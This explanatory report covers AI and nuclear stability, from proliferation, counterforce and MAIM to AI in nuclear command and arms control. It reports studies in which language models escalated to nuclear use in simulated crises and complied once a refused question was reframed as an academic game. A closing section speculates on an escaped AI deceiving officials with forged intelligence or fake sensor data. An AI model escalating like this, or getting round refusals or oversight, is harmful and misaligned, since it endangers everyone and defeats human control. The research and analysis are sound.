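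Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". That may be too strong, since the treaty and its inspections remain legally binding and no state withdrew after the conferences failed in 2015 and 2022. An Iranian withdrawal would do far more damage than another failure to agree on a document. The next conference is in 2031.

### American allies and their own weapons

South Korea is the ally most likely to build its own nuclear weapons. North Korean missiles can now reach American cities, so South Koreans have the same doubts about American protection that Europeans had in the Cold War. About three-quarters of the public supported a national bomb in a 2025 poll by the Asan Institute, a research centre in Seoul. Only about a third of South Korean officials, scholars and business leaders did in a 2024 survey by Victor Cha. The difference probably reflects the risks, which polls of the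 public seldom mention. South Korea depends on trade and imported uranium, and it could lose its American alliance.

South Korea is the kind of state that Miller expects sanctions to deter, but only if the United States would really impose them on an ally. In November 2025 the United States instead agreed to support a process towards civilian enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea. Plants for this work could serve the country's power stations, but they would also shorten the time it would need to build a bomb.

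Poland is much further from building a nuclear weapon. Prime Minister Donald Tusk told parliament in March 2025 that the country should look at options related to nuclear weapons, but Poland has no enrichment plant and no working nuclear power station. French protection or American nuclear bombs on Polish soil would be more realistic than a Polish weapon. Japan has the technology and about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France, but its public strongly opposes nuclear weapons.

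An ally with its own nuclear weapons would not have to rely on an American president's willingness to take risks to defend it. But it might lose American protection years before it had a force that could survive an attack, and its neighbours might build nuclear weapons too. A firmer American commitment, with allies more involved in planning, is cheaper and quicker than building a new arsenal, but it will reassure allies only if they believe the next president will keep it.

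### Keeping bomb material from terrorists

A terrorist group could not realistically enrich uranium or run a reactor, so it would have to steal or buy nuclear material. Bunn cites several government studies that concluded a group with enough material could plausibly make a crude bomb. Al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, both tried to get nuclear weapons. Deterrence works poorly against groups that have no territory to lose or that welcome death.

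Authorities have seized stolen highly enriched uranium or plutonium about 20 times. Most seizures involved small amounts, and no group is known to have obtained enough for a bomb. But these cases include only thefts that the authorities discovered, so they cannot show how much material is still missing.

The main defence is to keep weapons-usable nuclear material in fewer places and guard it better. Governments have converted many research reactors to uranium unsuitable for bombs and returned the old fuel to the United States or Russia. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, counts 22 countries with at least a kilogram of weapons-usable material, down from more than 50 in the early 1990s. The remaining sites need accurate records of their material, armed guards and checks on their own staff, since an insider can get past fences and alarms.

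## Could AI upset the balance between nuclear powers?

AI could upset the nuclear balance by helping one state find and destroy the weapons another would use to retaliate. A state might also attack a rival that seemed about to gain a decisive lead in AI. A reliable disarming strike would be very hard even with much better AI, so the more immediate danger is what governments might do because they fear one.

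### Finding hidden weapons

This worry is older than today's AI systems. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argued that technology was making nuclear arsenals harder to hide and protect. According to an abstract from King's College London, more accurate missiles threatened hardened silos, and better remote sensing threatened concealed forces. Lieber and Press recommended that the United States improve its counterforce weapons and avoid cutting its arsenal.

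Geist and Lohn drew on expert workshops at RAND for *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018) and concluded that AI could make the nuclear balance less stable by 2040 even if the technology advanced only modestly. It has advanced much faster than that. But Geist later argued that AI may help the side that is hiding. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes this idea of AI as a "fog of war machine", which improves deception and so helps deterrence survive.

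Truck-mounted missiles are probably the most exposed. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in November 2025 that the United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and AI is well suited to searching them for launchers.

The search has to be fast because launchers move. Suppose a satellite loses sight of a truck half an hour before a warhead arrives, and the truck can travel at 60 kilometres an hour. By the time the warhead arrives, the truck could be anywhere in a circle with a 30-kilometre radius, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. A 300-kiloton warhead flattens ordinary houses over about 67 square kilometres, so covering the circle would take more than 40 warheads. If the attacker could follow the truck and steer the warhead until three minutes before impact, the circle would shrink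 to 28 square kilometres and one warhead would be enough. Trucks that must stay on roads have less room to hide, but doubling their speed would still give them much more room.

Defenders can also hide launchers cheaply, for example by hanging netting over roads and building decoy trucks. If China built four convincing decoys for each of its roughly 130 truck-mounted ICBMs, an attacker that could not tell them apart would have to hit 650 vehicles. An AI system that recognised 95 per cent of the real launchers would let the attacker ignore most of the decoys, but it would miss six or seven launchers.

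Submarines are harder to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for them, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided underwater. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) suggests that satellites with radar or lasers could briefly reveal submarines, which underwater drones could then follow.

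A drone that could detect a submarine within 10 kilometres would cover about 314 square kilometres. Watching 50 million square kilometres of ocean would take about 160,000 drones, even if the areas they covered never overlapped. Doubling the detection range would cut the number to about 40,000. Russian and Chinese submarines usually stay closer to home, which leaves less water to search, but Russia and China can jam or destroy drones there more easily.

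Submarines were once more vulnerable. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet ones, which were noisier and had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Even so, Winter-Levy does not think the United States was ever close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet nuclear force.

### How reliable would a first strike have to be?

Suppose a state has 100 launchers and an attacker has the same chance, p, of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that no launcher survives is p¹⁰⁰.

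| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

Improving from 90 to 99 per cent would greatly reduce the damage from retaliation, but the attacker would still have a 63 per cent chance of suffering some. American strategists disagree about whether such damage limitation matters.

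Real failures would not be independent, because one software error or one successful trick could affect every launcher. In the extreme case, a tracking system has a 90 per cent chance of working perfectly, so that no launchers survive, and a 10 per cent chance of failing completely, so that all 100 do. Ten launchers still survive on average. The table can therefore understate the chances of both complete success and complete failure.

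An attacker could not easily tell which of these cases applied, because nobody can rehearse a strike on another country's entire nuclear force. A defender could save a new type of decoy or a new pattern of movement for a crisis, and an AI system trained on peacetime data might then fail everywhere at once. Lalwani doubts that a president would trust a system that gave the location of all of China's nuclear weapons with certainty.

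### Could missile defence and cyberattack make up the difference?

An attacker could tolerate a few surviving launchers if it could shoot down their missiles. AI could help interceptors tell warheads from decoys, but it would need reliable data about the decoys, and adversaries could hide or distort what their missile tests reveal. They could also bypass missile defences. Russia, for example, is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, and a state could smuggle a weapon into an enemy's territory.

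A cyberattack might delay the order to retaliate while the attacker searched for the remaining launchers. Winter-Levy considers this the most plausible way for AI to threaten command systems and the hardest to assess. Pimpale cites Mythos, an Anthropic AI model that is good at finding software flaws, as evidence that AI could confuse or delay a warning system. But an attacker could not test its malware on the real network, and a defender who discovered the malware might think a nuclear attack was about to begin.

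Pimpale's main argument is that by the mid-2030s, AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and produce, so the leading country could afford satellites, drones and interceptors that are too expensive today. Pimpale imagines a missile that costs $1 million and an interceptor that costs $10 million. If the interceptor's price fell to $100,000 and the missile's did not change, defence would become cheaper than attack.

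These figures do not support the conclusion very well. A tenfold saving would bring the interceptor down only to $1 million, the same price as the missile. Pimpale also uses the accounts of two rocket companies, in which production makes up 31 to 51 per cent of spending. Even if AI eliminated all other costs, the total would fall only to between a third and a half of its present level. A tenfold saving would require production costs to fall by at least two-thirds as well. That may be possible, since Pimpale notes that some satellite instruments sell for over $100,000 but contain parts worth a few thousand.

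Interceptors in orbit would have to be even cheaper. If only one in 500 is within reach of a launch, as in the earlier example, countering each extra missile would take 500 more interceptors, which would cost $50 million even at $100,000 each.

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most mental tasks, would end countries' vulnerability to nuclear attack. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that even a state without AGI would have many ways to get a weapon through. On present evidence, his argument is more convincing than Pimpale's forecast.

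The main reason for caution about Fearon's view is that if AI greatly accelerated military research, new threats could appear faster than states could replace forces such as missile submarines. Construction of the first American Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and is due to end in 2031, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025). An attacker would also need time to build drones and interceptors, and its rivals would see them. But better software for analysing data that a state already collects could arrive without any visible sign. Such software would most threaten states that depend heavily on truck-mounted missiles.

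### Fear of a first strike

Such software would be invisible, so a government would struggle to prove to its rivals that it had none. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to use their weapons in a crisis.

A worried state could prepare to launch on warning, making false alarms more dangerous. It could drive its launchers faster, causing more accidents, or let junior commanders fire if they lost contact with the leadership, making unauthorised use more likely. It could also build more warheads, giving its rivals reason to do the same. All of these steps would make the state's retaliatory force harder to destroy, so they could seem sensible to each government even though they raised the risk of war for everyone.

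### Why a state might attack over AI

A state falling behind in AI might fear that its rival would soon be able to dictate terms. Fearon and Robert Powell explained how a shift in power can cause a war that both sides would prefer to avoid, even if both know all the facts. The rising state cannot credibly promise to restrain itself once it is stronger. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

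Suppose states A and B are in dispute over a prize worth 100 to each. Each now has an even chance of winning a war and would lose 10 by fighting, so a war has an expected value of 40 to each. Both would do better to split the prize equally and get 50. But B is about to gain a lead in AI that will cut A's chance of winning to 10 per cent. A war would then be worth nothing to A, so B could take the whole prize without a fight. A therefore does better by attacking now, with an expected value of 40, than by waiting and getting nothing. B could promise to share the prize later, but it would have no reason to keep the promise.

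Nuclear weapons change this calculation. If a nuclear war would leave A worse off by a further 1,000, and attacking B carries a risk r of starting one, the attack is worth 40 − 1,000r to A. How much risk A should accept depends on what it expects to happen if it waits.

| What A expects if it waits | Value of waiting | Highest risk of nuclear war worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| B takes the whole prize | 0 | 4% |
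| A's surviving nuclear weapons protect 30 of the prize | 30 | 1% |
| A 10% chance that B destroys A, a loss of 1,000 | −100 | 14% |

If country A's nuclear weapons will still be able to survive an attack, country B cannot take what A would risk nuclear war to keep. As a commentary from LawAI, a research institute, points out, the winner of an AI race will not "rule the world" if nuclear deterrence survives. A then has less to fear from waiting, and attacking B is hardly ever worthwhile. The danger is much greater if A believes AI will make its nuclear weapons useless.

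Specialists disagree about how likely such an attack is. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by a RAND team led by Zachary Burdette, sets out the conditions that would make one more or less likely. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) places the RAND team at the low end of the range of views.

Rendall and colleagues also see reasons for doubt. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over apparently harmless research. But the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and evidence that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself might alarm leaders just as much. Rivalry over AI also adds to the danger of a war over Taiwan, because Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

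Leaders may soon find it harder to dismiss the possibility that AI could upset the nuclear balance. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, experts gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and many people now expect this within a decade. In July 2026, leading technologists warned that they "could be close to automating AI research", according to Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026). If AI systems did most of the work of improving AI, a small lead could become a large one within months, leaving rivals little time to negotiate or check whether their fears were justified.

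### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that this fear could keep the peace. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* explains that they expect great powers to see a rival's monopoly on superintelligence as a threat to their survival, and therefore to prevent it by force. A state might secretly sabotage a rival's AI training, attack its data centres with malware or, as a last resort, bomb them. If every state expected this response, none would try to dominate the others through AI.

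They called the idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction. To make it more stable, they proposed that states explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and make the work inside them easier to observe.

Under MAIM, a state would attack first, in peacetime, because of what intelligence agencies believe about a rival's research, whereas under nuclear deterrence it holds its fire unless an enemy attacks. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney object that MAIM lacks the clear red line and clearly visible attack that nuclear deterrence has.

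Satellites can detect a missile launch within about a minute, but a data centre training a dangerous system may look much like one that serves ordinary customers. Suppose one large AI project in 20 is a bid for dominance, and intelligence agencies identify 90 per cent of those bids but also suspect 10 per cent of the harmless projects. Only about a third of the suspected projects would be bids for dominance, so a state that sabotaged every project it suspected would mostly hit harmless ones.

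The threshold for acting is also unclear. Each new AI system may be only slightly better than the last, so no single improvement would seem worth a war. A state that acts early has weak evidence, but if it waits, its rival may already have trained the system and stored copies elsewhere. Pimpale likewise thinks sabotage would work only if it came early.

MAIM could also lead to serious escalation. Michael Mazarr of RAND argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could carry it out without using nuclear weapons. Small acts of sabotage are more believable, but they might delay a rival only briefly, as the Stuxnet worm did with Iran's nuclear program. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became well protected against sabotage, MAIM would depend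 entirely on the threat of missile attack.

AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that sabotaging a rival that seeks total power would be self-defence, and that norms adapt, since mutual assured destruction would also once have sounded absurd. Norms may well change, but states would need to agree on what to forbid and be able to recognise it. MAIM is more convincing as a prediction that states will sabotage each other's AI projects than as a plan for preventing war.

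### Agreed limits on AI

An agreement to limit AI could reduce the fear of a sudden shift in power. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Suppose winning the race is worth 100, losing it is worth −100, and an agreed halt is worth 0. For evenly matched rivals, the race is also worth 0 on average, so even a small risk of war, or of losing control of the AI, makes a halt better for both. A country that thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning values the race at 60. If a catastrophe is worth −1,000, that country should prefer a halt only if the race adds more than a 6 per cent risk of one.

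The leading country is therefore the hardest to persuade. Pimpale sees the same problem with a treaty to limit satellites, interceptors or the computing power used for military research, because only the country that is behind would gain from it. This view is too pessimistic if the leader also fears a preventive attack or losing control of its own systems.

Any limit would also need inspection. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the Perry World House volume, suggests starting with advanced chips, which few companies can make and which run in large, visible data centres. Inspectors could keep accounts of how each country uses its computing power and try to reduce the unexplained share. But counting chips does not show what they are used for, and better algorithms get more out of the same hardware. If the computing power needed for a task halved every year, a fixed limit would allow eight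 times as much work after three years.

Brundage accepts that military threats might have a role in enforcing such rules in extreme cases. This would be safer than MAIM in one respect, because states would have agreed beforehand on what counted as a violation. Negotiating such an agreement and developing ways to verify it took years for nuclear weapons, and there may not be as much time for AI.

The leading country could also try to reassure its rivals without a treaty. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States publicly promise not to use AI to threaten other countries' survival, and build respect for their sovereignty into the rules that its AI systems follow. They acknowledge that a future government might break the promise, especially if it had overwhelming power. But the promise could help even if rivals only partly believed it. Suppose China thought there was a 30 per cent chance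 that AI could give a country such power, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get it first, and a 40 per cent chance that it would then destroy China as a state. The combined chance is 6 per cent. If the promise halved the last estimate, the combined chance would fall to 3 per cent. In the earlier example, this would lower the risk of nuclear war worth accepting from 10 to 7 per cent.

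*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its own AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the AI race or limit its pace. By the same reasoning, the United States would be safer if China and Russia remained confident that their nuclear weapons could survive an attack, since they would then have less to fear from an American lead in AI. This has some precedent, as Patell and Guest note that the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces during the Cold War for stability instead of for winning a nuclear war.

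## What happens when AI enters nuclear warning and command?

AI could also change the risk of nuclear war through its use in a state's own nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems. There is no public evidence that any nuclear-armed state lets AI order a launch, and seven of the nine have promised in some form to leave that decision to people. A more likely danger is that leaders will still make the decision but rely on AI-generated warnings, intelligence and advice that they cannot check in the few minutes available.

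### Where nuclear forces use AI today

Public information about AI in nuclear systems is patchy. The United States publishes the most and China much less, while Indian officials are reluctant to discuss nuclear uses at all. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026), a survey for SIPRI, relies largely on technical, press and industry reports, which often say that a system contains AI without making clear how much the system depends on it.

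AI is probably limited to support work such as maintenance and monitoring, according to SIPRI's 2026 yearbook, as reported by The News (2026). Scharre and Depp (2026) similarly write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that the Pentagon is giving nuclear uses lower priority than conventional planning, intelligence analysis and office work. But support work can come close to command. Admiral Correll told Congress in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to Strategic Command's mission because it helps to interpret large streams of data, according to Kimball (2026) in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes American projects to use AI in missile warning.

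| Function | Reported uses of AI | What remains secret |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | Fault diagnosis in American NC3 equipment, upkeep of B-52 bombers, management of systems on Indian warships | How much the equipment depends on it |
| Sensing and warning | American software to remove false missile tracks, Chinese radars and early-warning platforms | Whether AI output feeds directly into an attack warning |
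| Intelligence | Data analysis at US Strategic Command | Which judgements about enemy nuclear forces rest on it |
| Planning | American conventional operations | Whether AI helps to choose nuclear targets |
| Advice to leaders | None confirmed | Whether advisers consult language models informally |
| Transmission of orders | Cybersecurity for American NC3 | How automated the Russian and North Korean arrangements are |

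*Compiled from Saalman, Agahi, Kimball, and Scharre and Depp.*

AI could reach nuclear command without anyone deciding to put it there. The Pentagon is linking the sensors and forces of all its services, with AI to help commanders interpret the data. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that integrating nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is one of the project's five lines of effort. Software bought for conventional war might then shape what officers see in a nuclear crisis. Kimball adds that a cyberattack on a shared network could look like an attack on nuclear forces. The Global Challenges Foundation considers this mixing of conventional and nuclear missions a greater concern than AI in NC3 itself.

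### How people can keep authority but lose control

Automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output over one's own judgement or other evidence, can cancel the benefit of a more accurate system. Suppose a warning system makes 10 mistakes in 1,000 cases and officers catch nine of them, so one gets through. A better system makes only one mistake in 1,000 cases, but officers come to trust it and catch only a tenth of its mistakes. On average, 0.9 mistakes in 1,000 cases then get through, almost as many as before.

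In 2003 an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, after its computer misclassified the aircraft as a missile. British investigators found that the operators, who had about a minute to decide, had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. Stanislav Petrov distrusted his computer's warning in 1983, but an officer would have less reason to doubt an AI system that had been right for years.

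AI can also leave commanders less time to decide. If they expect an enemy to plan and strike faster with AI, they may feel they have to respond faster too. SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025) warns that this could happen even if only conventional forces use AI.

Shared errors are harder to notice. Officers check a satellite warning against radar because the two are unlikely to fail in the same way, but that protection weakens if the same AI program interprets both. In the earlier example of a tense hour, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of attack, one alarm makes a real attack about 50 per cent likely. A second alarm from an independent detector raises this to 99.99 per cent. If half the errors that cause a false alarm in the first detector also cause one in the second, the probability rises only to about 67 per cent. An officer who did not know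 about the shared software would be almost certain of an attack when there was a one in three chance that both alarms were false.

An AI system may also recommend an action without giving reasons that anyone can examine, and SIPRI warns that such advice can bias a leader towards acting. Kimball describes a possible system that would give leaders a list of nuclear and non-nuclear responses within minutes of an attack. A president could choose freely from that list without knowing which options the software had left out.

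In the 2026 war with Iran, American forces sped up conventional targeting by using AI to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets. On 28 February, a strike on an elementary school in Minab killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Agahi cites it as an example of the danger of relying on AI assessments without properly checking the intelligence behind them. Even if the original mistake was human, faster targeting leaves less time to find it.

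### What AI could improve

AI could make false alarms rarer. In 2024 the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force to identify missiles by their speed, shape and altitude. Agahi suggests that AI could also compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier launches, or detect a faulty sensor. Such a check on the command network might have caught the bad chip behind the false alarms of 1980. Better warning systems would also miss fewer real attacks. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) points out that this would make a first strike less likely to succeed.

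If AI cut false alarms to a tenth, the detector in the example would produce one about every ten years instead of every year. An alarm in the tense hour would then be 91 per cent likely to be real, up from 50 per cent. But any remaining false alarm would be more convincing. The main obstacle to this improvement is a lack of data. Nobody has recorded a large nuclear attack, so developers have to train their systems on test launches, space launches and simulations, and a real attack might look different.

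Faster analysis could give leaders more time. In Blair's timeline of an American launch decision, six minutes pass between the warning teams' first assessment and the end of the president's briefing. If AI halved that time, the president would have about ten minutes to decide instead of seven. The benefit would disappear if the military used the extra minutes to launch sooner.

In peacetime, planners could use AI to test nuclear options and would have months to check the results. The tests might show that missiles fired at China would alarm Russian radar operators, or that a supposedly limited strike would also hit a command post. Some Chinese specialists also see benefits. Saalman cites the argument, from a 2018 Tsinghua University report, that better reconnaissance could give decision-makers more credible information when nuclear powers do not trust each other. Such information would be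 most useful if it reassured them that a rival was not preparing to attack.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested how large language models behave as leaders or advisers in simulated crises. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had five models run imaginary countries during a 14-day crisis. The models chose from 27 actions, which the researchers scored by severity. All the models escalated at first and none de-escalated over the whole crisis, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). The escalation was often sudden and followed no predictable pattern, and in rare cases it ended in the use of nuclear weapons.

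*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers shifted when the scenario changed. The game had no nuclear options, and the models in both studies are now several generations old.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored them from −95 to 1,000, with tactical nuclear use at 450, but showed the models only the descriptions. To represent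 accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced an action with a more violent one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

| Model | Games reaching tactical nuclear use | Games reaching a threat of strategic nuclear attack | Games reaching all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

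*Figures from Payne, for each model's own actions. Simulated accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars.*

No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of six games without a deadline and in all eight games with one. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. The samples are also small. Each model played 14 times, counting both sides of the game against itself, so a single case changes its percentage by 7 points.

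*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, found far less nuclear use. It put 151 scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model had to recommend one of five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. Every model chose nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time, but nuclear threats made up 8 to 22 per cent of answers, depending on the model. Random choice would have selected each option 20 per cent of the time.

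The models' answers were often unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use more often when advising North Korea (31 per cent of the time) than when advising the United States (10 per cent). Telling the models that the state's survival was in danger and raising the option of a nuclear strike increased the rate of these choices by at most 8 percentage points.

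In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise the only nuclear-armed side in a conflict, so there was no risk of retaliation. Some recommended a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English. Several refused to answer a direct question about nuclear use, but all nine took part when Touchent presented the same decision as a move in an academic game. A refusal in one test is therefore weak evidence that a model would refuse in a command post.

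### What these games can and cannot show

Language models appear much readier to use nuclear weapons in Payne's games than in the benchmark, partly because the games involved more decisions. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. If a model had a 2 per cent chance of choosing nuclear use on each turn, it would do so at least once in 28 per cent of games. The actual figures were 64 to 86 per cent, so other differences must also contribute, such as the exchange of threats and the models' role as leaders instead of advisers. Payne's games also always ended with a winner, which gave the models little reason to compromise.

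None of these studies can show how often a real leader or adviser would recommend nuclear use. A model loses nothing in a simulated war and may respond to it as fiction. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people play the same scenarios, so their results do not show whether the models were more aggressive than human players would have been. Lamparth and colleagues did compare models with human players, but did not include nuclear options.

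The games are better for finding faults that would matter in any adviser. An aide who asked a model the same question five times would get both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations in about a quarter of the benchmark's escalation cases, and could report whichever he preferred. The deadline effect also matters because a president facing a missile attack would have a deadline. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing the exact systems officials would use, including their instructions, documents and tools, and studying whether the advice changes people's decisions.

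### Promises of human control

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* records. This promise covers only the decision, not the warnings and advice that lead to it. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France had promised more broadly to keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" such decisions. The Trump administration repeated much of the 2022 language in May 2026.

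American law is narrower than this policy. In the defence act for 2025, Congress made it policy that AI must not weaken the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear orders. An AI system could shape everything the president knew about an attack without breaching that principle, as long as people carried out the order.

China has become less specific about human control of nuclear weapons since 2024. Its November 2025 white paper calls for human control of "all relevant weapons systems" without singling out nuclear ones. Saalman takes this as a sign that China's position could change.

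Russia calls human control an important constraint on military AI, but opposes putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because they have no clear legal definition. In a 2026 report to the other NPT parties, it said human judgement plays "a decisive role" in nuclear matters, with strict oversight by its top leaders. These statements would still allow a semi-automatic system like Perimeter, which kept a few officers in the process.

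India and Pakistan have also endorsed human control, but Israel and North Korea have not. North Korean law provides for automatic retaliation in some cases. A state might even see an advantage in automation. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them.

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, a resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. It calls for human control and oversight of these systems, according to the United Nations, and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put this into practice. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted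 against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained, RSIS (2026) reports. Three of the opponents had promised human control in 2022, so their votes show how hard it will be to turn separate national promises into a common rule, not that they want automated launches.

### Making the promises checkable

States have not agreed on what their promises of human control mean. A SIPRI report from October 2025 found little clarity about national positions or the meaning of terms such as "human in the loop". The Arms Control Association says the major nuclear powers are not discussing how to put human control into practice or enforce it.

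Even with agreed definitions, software is harder to inspect than a missile silo. No government will let a rival study its NC3 closely, because that could reveal how to disable it. Programmers can also change the code after the inspectors leave.

Some limits on AI would be easier to check than others. Kimball proposes keeping AI warning software physically disconnected from launch systems, banning AI from choosing nuclear targets, and having governments report regularly to an international group of experts. An inspector could in principle confirm that two networks have no connection, but an officer could still act on what the AI displayed. A ban on AI in targeting would be almost impossible for foreign inspectors to verify. National auditors with security clearances could examine much more, perhaps as part of a wider fail-safe review.

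Governments could also measure human control directly. In exercises, they could show officers AI warnings without revealing that they were false, and count how many the officers rejected. Officers would have to reject the false warning in all of 59 independent trials for a government to be 95 per cent confident that they accept fewer than one in 20. Such results would be much better evidence of control than a written promise. A government might refuse to publish poor results, since an enemy would learn from them how to deceive its officers, but it could still use them to decide whether a system was safe to keep.

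### An AI outside human control

An AI system that had escaped human control might interfere with nuclear forces by launching cyberattacks or deceiving officials. Rendall and colleagues note that AI could threaten command systems, and that the superpowers' methods for managing nuclear risk do not yet cover AI more advanced than people. This danger is speculative, and there is no good basis for estimating its probability.

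An AI would have difficulty launching missiles directly. In the United States, it would need valid codes and would have to fool more than one crew. Deceiving people would probably be easier, for example with forged intelligence, a fake message from a leader or false sensor data. Such deception would be most dangerous in a crisis, when officials already expected an attack. Human hackers could try the same things, so isolated networks, independent sensors and confirmation through a separate channel would help against both.

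An AI that depended on power stations and data centres would have a strong reason to avoid a nuclear war, unless it expected people to shut it down or did not understand the consequences of its actions. It could still cause an alarm by accident, for instance by breaking into a military network to get more computing power. The risk would be greater if governments had connected AI agents to warning and command networks, because a system that went out of control would already be inside their defences.

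## Which agreements and safeguards lower the risk of nuclear war?

Governments can lower the risk of nuclear war by agreeing on limits with their rivals or by changing their own forces and procedures. Almost no agreed limits remain. New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia with no treaty cap on their long-range nuclear weapons for the first time since 1972. In November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents promised to discuss nuclear risks but set no date. For now, better crisis communications and changes a state can make on its own are more realistic than a new treaty.

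### What arms control can do, and why it is rare

An arms control treaty can cap forces, help each side learn what the other has, and slow the competition between them. The information is useful even if the caps are high. An American planner who cannot tell whether Russia has deployed 1,550 warheads or 2,200 may prepare for 2,200, and a Russian planner who is unsure about American forces may do the same. Both countries then build weapons they would not have wanted if they had known how many warheads the other had.

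Governments sign arms control treaties for mixed reasons. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three aims, disarmament, stability and military advantage, and argues that the Nixon administration pursued a combination of them in the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

Arms control agreements are still rare, and Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspection is the reason. Inspectors must see enough to catch cheating, but what they see may also help their own country plan an attack. If any inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would also reveal too much, the two sides cannot make a deal, even if both would prefer one to an arms race. Coe and Vaynman find failures of this kind in Iraq after 1991, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. Iraq had some reason to fear inspection, because American intelligence used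 the UN inspections to spy on Saddam Hussein's security forces.

The problem is worse for small arsenals, as Weisiger notes in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*. Suppose inspections reveal where 20 mobile launchers are hidden. A country with 300 launchers still has 280 in hiding, but a country with 30 has only 10. China therefore has a better reason for secrecy than Russia does, though that reason weakens as China's arsenal grows.

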